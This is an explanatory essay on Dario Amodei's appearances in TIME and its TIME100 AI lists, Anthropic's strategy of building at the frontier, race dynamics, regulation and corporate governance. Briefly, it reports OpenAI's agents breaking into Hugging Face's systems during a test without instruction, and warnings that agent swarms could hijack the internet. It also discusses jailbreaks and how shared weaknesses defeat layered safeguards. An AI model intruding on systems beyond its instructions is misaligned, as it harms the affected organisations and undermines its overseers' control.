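# Dario Amodei in TIME magazine and on the TIME100 AI lists

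## Amodei on TIME's lists, 2023 to 2026

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. TIME magazine has included him in every edition of the TIME100 AI, its yearly list of the 100 people it judges most influential in artificial intelligence, since the list began in 2023. He also appeared on its older TIME100 list in 2025 and 2026, and on a Person of the Year cover in December 2025.

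Amodei trained as a physicist. According to Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023), he received his doctorate there in 2011 and is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. According to Wikipedia's *Dario Amodei*, he worked at the Chinese internet company Baidu from November 2014 to October 2015, then at Google, and in 2016 joined OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, now its president, and other former senior staff of OpenAI. In November 2023, OpenAI's board approached him about replacing Sam Altman as chief executive and possibly merging the two companies. He declined both offers.

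Much of Amodei's standing in the field comes from his work on scaling laws at OpenAI. As an interviewer in TIME's *The Leadership Brief* put it to him, a system trained with more computing power and data becomes predictably more capable. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by about the same fraction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues measured the trend when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would continue at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. The trend is empirical, and Amodei told TIME that progress "could stop any time".

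The second idea behind Anthropic is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend and value. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the people who left OpenAI with him shared two beliefs: that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that computing power alone would not give a model its values. Fortune's *Dario and Daniela Amodei* attributes the siblings' departure to concerns that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would compromise safety. Both accounts may be true, but the second gives Anthropic a harder standard to meet, because frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far) are expensive to build, and by March 2025 the company had raised $8 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

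### How TIME chooses the names

TIME started the AI list after the release of ChatGPT. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, editor in chief Sam Jacobs (2023) wrote that for the first edition, editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources and cut hundreds of nominations down to 100. They interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, said TIME wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who were grappling with the ethics of AI, and innovators using AI on social problems. For the third edition, the press release from TIME (2025) again described months of research and recommendations from industry leaders and experts.

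The TIME100 is broader than the TIME100 AI list, covering politics, sport, health and culture. *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a selection with input from editors and reporters around the world. The 2026 edition included Dolores Huerta, the 96-year-old campaigner for workers and women. Guests often write the TIME100 tributes and normally praise their subjects, while TIME's own journalists write most of the AI entries and can be critical.

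TIME does not certify in either case that its subjects are right. Jacobs called the first AI list "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind the technology. It included both Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who marvelled at the speed of innovation, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the dangers. The editor's letter in TIME (2024) describes conversations with two people from the second list on a single day. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the editor that bringing AI to its users was among the company's biggest improvements in 20 years. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who heads the messaging app Signal, said she was alarmed by the dangers.

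Editorial judgement also produces odd omissions. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list* complained that the list left out the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD but included Paris Hilton and Ben Affleck. Huang was on the 2025 list and is unlikely to have lost his influence within a year. TIME probably just prefers new names. Jacobs (2026), in *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, advertised "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". Repeat appearances are therefore more informative than absences. Only Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei were in the Leaders section in both 2025 and 2026.

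### The four TIME100 AI entries

The first entry, in September 2023, covers both siblings, Dario, then 40, and Daniela, then 36. TIME built the piece around a pun on "aligned", quoting Daniela as saying that since childhood they had "always felt very aligned". It credited Anthropic with pioneering work in mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to read what is going on inside an AI system, somewhat like a brain scan, whereas other methods rely on the text the system produces. TIME reported that the Amodeis believe they are taking a safer and more responsible approach than other companies building such systems, but it did not endorse that belief.

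Dario's main statement in that entry was that Anthropic's existence might cause other organisations to become more like it. He called this "part of our theory of change", meaning Anthropic's account of how its work is supposed to improve the world. Rivals have little reason to copy a company that has fallen far behind, so this only works if Anthropic stays near the front, which means building frontier models.

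Billy Perrigo, a TIME correspondent, took up that point a year later in TIME's *Dario Amodei* (2024), where the chief executive appears without his sister. Perrigo starts with the scaling laws, which he says Amodei "helped prove" as a young researcher. They gave technology companies the confidence to spend previously unthinkable sums on training. By the same logic, Perrigo argues, AI becomes harder to hold back as computing power and data become more plentiful, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Amodei's best-known scientific contribution therefore helped create the situation that worries him.

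Perrigo reports three worries. Humans may lose control of AI that becomes smarter than they are. Before AI reaches that point, non-state groups could use it to make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. And a superintelligent system might not act in humanity's interests. Amodei answers that laboratories have to build the most powerful models and experiment on them, because nobody can learn to make such systems safe without getting close to the danger.

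Perrigo replies, "That argument may be true, but it's also good for business." He adds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was by some measures the most powerful model available to the public when it came out, and that the company expected nearly $850 million in revenue that year.

A belief can be both profitable and true, so this is a weak rebuttal, and Perrigo does not offer it as one. But someone who earns money from a conclusion has less reason to look for flaws in it, so an outsider should want evidence that doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity. The entry includes some. Anthropic gave the British government's AI Safety Institute early access to a version of Claude 3.5 for testing, and was the first AI company to say publicly that it had given such access. It was also the first to commit to building safety measures in proportion to a new model's risks before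 training the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later made similar commitments.

That last fact is the best evidence in TIME's entries for what Amodei had said in 2023, but it shows only that one event followed another. OpenAI and DeepMind also faced pressure from governments and their own researchers, and Perrigo does not show that they would have acted differently without Anthropic. The commitments were voluntary, and Anthropic changed its own in 2026. Amodei makes a smaller claim in the remark to TIME that Perrigo quotes at the end. He says Anthropic has tried to turn its safety commitments into an advantage, "rather than something that hurts us".

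The commercial half of Perrigo's sentence has held up very well. Fortune puts Anthropic's valuation at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and Wikipedia estimates it at $965 billion in May 2026, almost sixteen times as much about fourteen months later. Valuations can't show whether the other half is true, that building dangerous models is the way to make them safe.

Perrigo also wrote the next two entries. In August 2025, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* listed Amodei alone again, among the Leaders, as chief executive of Anthropic. Mike Krieger, the company's chief product officer, had a separate entry among the Innovators.

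TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), published on 27 August, again listed the siblings together, as co-founders. Their entry is third among the Leaders, after one for three OpenAI executives and one for Musk. The pairing is probably weak evidence of how Daniela's standing compares with earlier years, because TIME also grouped Altman with OpenAI's president and its chief research officer. TIME's *Jack Clark* (2026) profiles another Anthropic co-founder on the list.

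The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), a Reuters report, placed the fourth list amid debate over AI's impact. Amodei had already had a public dispute with the Pentagon that year. A month after the list came out, Berkowitz's *AI's man of the moment* (2026) described how he went from being the target of a smear campaign by Trump supporters, to a butt of jokes on *Saturday Night Live*, to a guest at a private White House dinner with the president. Amodei had become the face of AI in America, "like it or not". TIME chooses people for their influence, so his place on the 2026 list needed little defence.

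### The TIME100 tribute and Person of the Year

The actor and investor Ashton Kutcher wrote *Dario Amodei*, the 2025 TIME100 tribute and the warmest text about Amodei on any of these lists. Kutcher calls him kind, praises his training in physics and neuroscience, and cites his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as the work of a leader grappling with AI's potential to both liberate and disrupt. His central claim is that while others race to deploy more powerful systems, Amodei "deliberately applies the brakes, insisting that safety precede capability". He compares Amodei to a bridge builder who tests every beam before letting anyone cross.

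This is hard to reconcile with what Perrigo had written about seven months earlier. A company whose model was by some measures the most powerful publicly available is not obviously slowing down. The bridge comparison also doesn't fit Amodei's argument as Perrigo relays it. A bridge builder finishes testing before letting anyone cross, but Amodei argues that the important tests require the most powerful models to exist already, so capability has to come first, or at least at the same time.

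Some evidence supports Kutcher's description. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022, and its commitment to prepare safety measures before training could slow development if the company follows it. A fair description would be that Amodei accepts some delays and conditions but otherwise moves about as fast as his competitors. Kutcher may have left out that speed because he co-founded Sound Ventures, which "invests in Anthropic", as TIME discloses in its closing line.

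Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela both made the TIME100 in 2026. UC Santa Cruz, where Daniela graduated in 2009, celebrated the choice and described the pair as central to conversations about AI guardrails, usage and safety.

Between the two TIME100 lists, TIME named a group, the "Architects of AI", its 2025 Person of the Year. One of the issue's two covers reworked the famous 1930s photograph of construction workers eating lunch on a steel beam. Fortune's *Time names the architects of AI as its 2025 Person of the Year* (2025) lists the eight people on the beam: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Lisa Su of AMD, Musk, Huang, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei, and Fei-Fei Li, an AI pioneer who now runs a startup. The cover story, *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* by Campbell, Perrigo and Andrew Chow (2025), opens with Huang. TIME explains in the subtitle that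 it chose these people because they drove the economy, shaped geopolitics and changed how the public interacts with the world.

Those reasons concern effects, good or bad. The German broadcaster DW noted that earlier choices, in a series dating back to 1927, include Stalin and Hitler, and that TIME had also written about AI's harm to the environment and its replacement of human labour and art. The cover shows Amodei sitting on the same beam as the competitors whom Kutcher had contrasted with him that spring, and does not single him out for caution.

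### TIME's interests

Marc Benioff, who owns TIME with his wife Lynne, is chief executive of Salesforce, a software company that has invested in Anthropic. Jacobs disclosed in 2023 that the Benioffs and Salesforce had invested in AI companies, and said TIME would note this where relevant. The note under Perrigo's 2024 entry names Anthropic but does not give the size of the stake. The 2025 list also included Adam Evans, the head of Salesforce's AI division.

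The investment by TIME's owner is relevant, but readers should not make too much of it. The entry with the Salesforce note contains the most sceptical sentence about Amodei on any of the lists, which would be surprising if the magazine were protecting that investment. The editor's letter for the 2025 list (TIME, 2025) also mentions partnerships with OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, and with Scale AI, which supplies training data. If business interests were influencing the coverage, they would not all favour Anthropic. They would more plausibly favour attention to the AI industry as a whole, which a yearly list of its 100 most influential people provides.

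The lists also earn money. The State of AI (2026) names Deloitte as the main sponsor of the 2026 edition and Booking.com and Cognizant as partners, and reports that sponsors' chief executives speak at TIME's dinner. Companies get publicity simply by having someone chosen. Within hours of publication, the robot maker AGIBOT and the image library Shutterstock had announced their own honourees. Cognizant's chief executive was on the 2025 list, a year before the company's partnership in the 2026 edition. That doesn't show that TIME trades places for money, because a large consulting firm with an AI business might get both on its own merits. Anthropic is not one of the three sponsors, so the Salesforce stake is the more important interest in Amodei's case.

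## The 2024 cover story and interview: safety and the race between companies

Perrigo had already profiled Amodei in *Inside Anthropic*, TIME's cover story of May 2024, when he wrote that year's list entry. The cover story draws on three days at the company's San Francisco headquarters, a two-hour interview with Amodei that month, and conversations with nine senior employees. In June, TIME published a longer excerpt from the interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog*, which also covers money, government and inequality.

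### The withheld Claude

The cover story opens in the summer of 2022. Anthropic, then a startup of roughly 50 people, had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and the staff named it Claude. Releasing it could have made the company rich and famous, but Amodei kept it in-house for more safety testing because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway.

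Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

The dates vary a little between accounts. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, not the summer. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in March 2025, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months. Anthropic's reason for eventually releasing Claude was that the gap between it and the best public systems had become smaller. By then a competitor had already started the race, so holding Claude back no longer served its purpose.

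The episode is good evidence that Amodei was willing to give up money for safety, and many people in the AI-safety community took it that way. It's much weaker evidence that such sacrifices work. Anthropic gave up billions of dollars by not releasing Claude that summer, and this delayed the race by perhaps three months.

Anthropic had earlier held back because it was afraid of starting a race between AI companies, but by March 2024 it was no longer holding back in the same way. Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable system available to the public, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Amodei therefore needed to argue why Anthropic should be leading the race.

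### The argument for building at the frontier

Pieced together from the cover story, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows yet how dangerous advanced AI will be. Amodei calls this "an empirical question" and says Anthropic does not hold a fixed set of beliefs about the answer.
2. To answer it, researchers have to build and study powerful systems.
3. A company that has such systems can set safety norms for the industry. Anthropic's main attempt is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until it has strong enough safeguards.
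4. Competitors feel pressure to adopt similar norms, which is what Amodei means by a "race to the top".
5. Governments eventually turn the shared norms into binding law.

A year earlier, Anthropic had explained why it needed powerful systems. It said the most serious problems might only appear in models close to human level. Some safety methods only work on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effectiveness changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

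These are good reasons for somebody to study frontier models, but they don't explain why the same company should sell them. In 2022 Anthropic did research on its own frontier model without releasing it publicly. Cost connects the research to the sales. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion in 2024. The trend suggested about $10 billion for the generation after that. A laboratory with these costs needs customers, or investors who expect it to have customers, so its research programme depends on competing.

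Critics say that Anthropic intensifies the race between AI companies, whatever its research discovers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a recent version of this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and that this induces other companies to run both races too. He considers Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate", which would make this a bad trade.

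Amodei accepts part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He added that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses this against him, arguing that if Anthropic could influence its competitors from second place, it has less reason to try for first. That seems right, but Amodei concedes less than it sounds, because a company has to do almost as much to stay close enough to the front to be copied as it does to lead.

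In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak complained that the statement hardly discussed anyone's incentives, or why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei has since described one reason they might. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

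In this account, the pressure comes from competition for staff, which is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits reasonably well, since Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within a few months. No competitor seems to have copied the decision to hold back a finished product for half a year.

Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI think tank, worried instead that competitors might copy the policy and then none of them would keep to it. He told Perrigo that the companies had set up "a process that could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He didn't think the policies were bad, but he wanted governments to build regulation around them so that companies would not set their own thresholds.

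Strait's worry looks well founded. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic was proud of giving Britain's AI safety institute early access to a model in 2024, but two years later it declined to submit its latest one, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Profit may not have been the motive in either case, but a company can drop a voluntary practice for any reason, which makes Strait's point somewhat stronger than he put it.

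### Three plans for three possible worlds

Amodei told Perrigo that what Anthropic should do depends on how hard it turns out to be to align AI with human values. If it is easy, Anthropic should move ahead and focus on harms such as misuse. If it is hard, the company should focus on the breakthroughs needed to reduce catastrophic risks. If it is nearly impossible, Anthropic should gather "very strong evidence" and tell government officials that there is "a clear and present danger". He said he could not do that in 2024 because "I don't think it would be credible".

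The plans go back to Anthropic's 2023 statement, which calls the scenarios optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. The statement also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, a warning missing from the cover story. This is a serious problem for the whole approach, because if a model would pass its safety tests whether alignment is easy or nearly impossible, researchers can't use a pass to determine which is true. Anthropic concluded that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence to the contrary.

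Better tests might help, and Amodei told Perrigo he hoped to get them by looking inside the model. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that its researchers had found millions of "features" inside a version of Claude. These are combinations of artificial neurons that represent individual concepts, and the researchers could change how Claude behaved by switching them on and off. This was real progress, but finding many of a model's concepts falls far short of showing that it has no hidden aims.

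In July 2023, before the cover story, Amodei told US senators that AI systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025. By his own later account, this was a little early. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was the model that proved AI's strategic importance, because of the cybersecurity risks it revealed, and that he expected biological risks might soon follow.

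That September he came closer to sounding the alarm. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He called for the industry to slow down, but this isn't the third plan, since he still believes that companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

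Another problem with the third plan is that it relies on a company to announce that its own business is too dangerous to continue. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was very concerned about the risks in September and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", its planned sale of shares to the public. Going public doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere, but it gives many more people a financial reason to hope that alignment turns out to be easy.

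### The prisoner's dilemma, with numbers

Amodei compared his 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Perrigo describes it in words, but invented numbers make it easier to see. Suppose two laboratories have each trained a powerful model but haven't finished testing it. Each can wait or release its model, and a higher score is better for the laboratory that gets it.

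| One laboratory's choice | Its score if the other waits | Its score if the other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 1 |
| Release | 4 | 2 |
| Release, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the other lab waits, a lab scores 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If the other lab releases, it scores 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better by one point either way, so both labs release and each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had waited. In 2022 Anthropic waited while OpenAI released, which in this model gives Anthropic 1 and OpenAI 4.

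Now suppose there is a penalty of 2 for an unsafe release. If the other laboratory waits, releasing scores 2 and waiting scores 3; if the other releases, releasing scores 0 and waiting scores 1. Waiting is better in both cases, so both laboratories wait, each scores 3, and neither is penalized. Any penalty above 1 is enough, as long as it is certain. If the authorities catch only half of unsafe releases, a penalty of 2 lowers a laboratory's score by 1 on average, which exactly cancels the advantage of releasing, so the laboratory has no reason to wait.

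"I want to change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma," Amodei told Perrigo. That requires someone who can change the scores.

In 2024 Anthropic's leaders put a lot of hope in the market. Jack Clark, its policy chief, described the company's essential bet as "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". In the table's terms, the bet works if the laboratory that waits gains more than one point's worth of staff and customers from the one that releases. Fortune provided some evidence for the bet when it reported that safety helps Anthropic sell, because business customers care about many of the problems its researchers study, such as whether a model follows instructions. But those customers are paying for reliability in their own work, and they have much less reason to pay for protection against the risk that worries Amodei most, a disaster that would mostly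 hurt other people.

He seems to have lost some confidence in the market himself. In a January 2026 passage that Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei predicted that the commercial race would keep intensifying and make it harder to focus on the risks of AI acting autonomously. He concluded that "the only solution is legislation".

The laboratories could instead agree among themselves to wait. However, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a pact between competitors to hold back a product looks a lot like a cartel, and that antitrust law might forbid it. Amodei suggested in his September plan that the US government could issue waivers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

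The remaining option is government regulation, and Amodei wants the US to treat frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and a power to block or reverse a release that fails. This would be a real penalty, since a company that cannot release its model loses the whole benefit of going first. His plan to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies is weaker on its own. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision only works because serious government penalties back it up. Evaluators make it more likely that someone notices an unsafe release, but without a penalty they don't change the companies' incentives.

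A national law also applies only within one country. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that if one laboratory paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is". The same could be true of a country. Amodei and Clark were already telling officials in 2024 that the US had to stay ahead of China. It's hard to ask American companies to stop racing each other while asking the US to win a race with China, and Amodei's proposals for talks with China are so far the least developed part of his plan.

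### The suspicion of regulatory capture

Perrigo reports that some critics see the calls for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. These critics include both sceptics of AI hype and "accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible. Amodei replied that it was "just not true" that much of what Anthropic advocates would help the large companies. A year later, Fortune (2025) described him vehemently denying that he wanted to control the industry.

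Anthropic's record partly supports him. It backed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic says that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that it supported this exemption to protect startups. This is a fairly good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to overload small competitors with paperwork.

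A narrower version of the charge still holds, because rules modelled on what Anthropic already does will cost it less than they cost other large companies. A rule that favoured big companies might well have hurt Anthropic in 2024, when it was the smallest of the frontier laboratories, but would probably help it at its 2026 valuation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic is winning it. He concludes that regulation is necessary and that Amodei shouldn't be the one to design it, which is compatible with most of what Amodei has proposed.

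Other critics told TIME that Anthropic's focus on existential risk distracts from nearer problems such as bias, copyright infringement and the environmental cost of training. Amodei told TIME that he thinks of Anthropic less as an AI safety company than as a company focused on public benefit. That describes his intent more than it answers the critics, and the RSP is mostly about catastrophes.

### Safeguards, pauses and open models

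In the June excerpt, the interviewer pointed out that developers steer their models towards good behaviour without removing the dangerous capabilities, which users can sometimes reach through "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Amodei said the science was at an early stage and the methods would probably never be perfect. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but it is hard for anything to get through ten of them.

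Mediocre safeguards can apparently combine into an excellent one. If each of ten layers misses 20% of attacks, and the misses are independent, about one attack in ten million (0.2 to the tenth power) gets through all ten.

This result holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all ten layers share, perhaps because engineers built them on the same underlying model. Then at least 1% of attacks get through, about 100,000 times as many as with independent layers, and an eleventh layer with the same weakness won't help. Real attackers also look for shared weaknesses, and they can try again with little effort. Amodei said that developers would have to combine "a lot of different things", and how much the layers differ probably matters more than how many there are.

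When the interviewer asked whether such a strategy was responsible given the stakes, Amodei said he would prefer an ideal world, but that companies and nations were in fact competing. He said that if Anthropic could demonstrate that the risks were real, the world might stop and consider "for at least a little bit". He thought such a halt would be rare, could only be brief, and would take extraordinary circumstances.

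He was more positive about a halt that nobody had to negotiate. If models stopped improving with more computing power, he told TIME, in some ways that would be "good for the world", because "it would restrain everyone at the same time". This follows from the prisoner's dilemma, since a technical limit would bind every laboratory at once without enforcement. He then called progress a fact of nature that "we don't get to choose", which is only half right, because people decide whether to pay for a $10 billion training run, even though nature determines what it would produce.

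Amodei has since changed his position on slowing down, and now argues that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His position on stopping is mostly the same. He maintains that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

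The bacteria comparison is a fair point about alignment research, but legislators could have used a slower 2023 to catch up, whether or not that year's models were worth studying. In June 2026 Amodei himself complained that policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

The interviewer also asked about Meta, which was releasing models not far behind Anthropic's for anyone to download. Amodei prefers to call these open-weight models, because the weights are the numbers a model learns in training. He told TIME that the issue was "almost a red herring", since he was concerned about how powerful a model was, not whether it was open. He suspected that most companies, probably including Meta, would stop publishing weights before their models reached a worrying level. The economics of competition are also much the same, because someone still has to run an open model on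 expensive computers.

He has been fairly consistent about this. When he discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, at CFR in 2025, his worry was that a company in China could now match American engineering. But the economics of open models may be the least important thing about them. A developer that hosts its own model can add safeguards after release or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards, and nobody can take the copies back. Amodei now wants governments to have the power to reverse an unsafe release, but that power would come too late for an open-weight model, so regulators would have to catch the danger before anyone published the weights.

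## The companion article: a company built to avoid OpenAI's mistakes

Alongside the cover story, TIME published a second article by Perrigo, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Readers often confuse the two, which both quote Amodei. The cover story is mostly about Anthropic's strategy, while the companion article is about who controls the company and whether they could choose safety when it costs money.

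A crisis at OpenAI six months earlier prompted the article. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. The directors could do this because they ran a nonprofit that governed the company and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, campaigned against the decision, and Altman was back within five days. Over that Thanksgiving weekend, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

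Whether he was right depends on what went wrong at OpenAI. For investors, the problem was that directors could wreck a company worth more than $80 billion without answering to them. Someone worried about safety might be more troubled that the directors made a decision and couldn't enforce it. Anthropic's structure addresses the investors' concern fairly well, but the safety concern much less well.

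Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, so he knew the company's rules better than most people. He told TIME that watching the crisis made him feel Anthropic's governance "was the right approach", because "all these checks and balances" made it much harder for something similar to happen.

### The structure in 2024

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company in Delaware law whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Israel explained that shareholders would find it harder to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). When Elon Musk made a very high offer for the company, the directors' duty to shareholders more or less obliged them to accept, even if they thought he would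 run it badly. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered how he would run it.

This protects a cautious board from its investors but doesn't require caution. Israel called it "a flexibility, not a mandate", and said he knew of no way for the public to sue if the board neglected its mission. The protection also wouldn't have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, since they already had more freedom from shareholders than Anthropic's directors have.

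In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members hold no shares in the company but can elect and remove some of its directors. When Perrigo wrote the article, the Trust elected one of five directors. That number was due to rise to two in July 2024 and three in November, because Anthropic had passed the required fundraising milestones. The Trust also gets advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, among them the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who soon left for a government job.

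However, the directors the Trust elects owe shareholders the same duties as the other directors do. Israel said that was partly why they probably couldn't do anything as drastic as firing Altman. But Perrigo pointed out that these directors will also face much the same incentives as the rest of the board. I think the central compromise in the design is that these shared duties reassured Anthropic's investors but made the Trust a weaker check on the company.

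A supermajority of shareholders can also strip the trustees of their powers by rewriting the Trust's rules without their consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion between them, but Israel said they could not use this provision to take control because neither company's shares carried votes. A person familiar with the matter told TIME that each owned less than 15%. Amodei said these stakes were "just worlds apart" from Microsoft's right to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment.

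Non-voting shares stop an investor from taking over by vote. But Microsoft didn't need votes to influence OpenAI in 2023, when the board wasn't accountable to shareholders. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff had influence because the company depended on Microsoft's money and the staff's work. Anthropic also depends on its investors and staff, and its staff hold equity. Nothing in Anthropic's 2024 structure would have prevented a similar campaign against its board.

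### Reasons and objections

Amodei told TIME that markets handle many things very well but leave out externalities, or harms to people outside a transaction. His examples were AI models acting autonomously, threats to national security, and damage to the economy. Israel described how this affects a model's release. A company earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, but its researchers become more confident that a model is safe the longer they test it. A board that answers only to shareholders will tend to stop testing too early, because other people bear much of the risk.

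That is a good argument for constraining AI companies, but economists usually treat externalities as a reason for taxes or regulation, since a company has little reason to restrain itself. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, reached a similar conclusion in an article for The Economist that Perrigo quotes. They applauded genuine private efforts, but expected self-regulation without outside oversight to be "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". Their own experience supports this view, since they lost despite having more legal freedom than Anthropic's directors have.

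Daniel Colson, who ran the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit research group, told TIME that Anthropic's overwhelming priority was to keep up at the frontier, so its board might feel obliged to accept a big technology company's terms when it ran short of money. He thought Anthropic had done a good job and had a better structure than OpenAI, but he called such structures "extremely illegitimate" as a way of governing human-level AI. This objection would apply even if the Trust worked perfectly, because the company's executives chose the first trustees and the public, which bears the risk, had no say.

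### The structure after the 2026 share offering

Anthropic completed its IPO on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, shows how much its governance has changed since Perrigo's article.

| | May 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the Trust elects | 1 of 5, due to become 3 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| Who elects the other directors | Shareholders with voting stock | Voting shareholders, with 50.1% of votes going to the founders |
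| Who can overrule the Trust | A supermajority of voting shareholders | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Amazon's and Google's stakes | Under 15% each, non-voting | 14.6% and 13.4%, non-voting |

The Trust gained its majority later than TIME had been led to expect. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. Its appointees probably became an actual majority on 14 April, about 17 months after the date in Perrigo's article, with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

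The Trust lost its majority in May, when Jay Kreps, the first director it had elected, resigned. In early October, loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that his seat was still empty, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three others. The chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. For more than four months, Amodei could therefore have won a vote that split the board along those lines. The Trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

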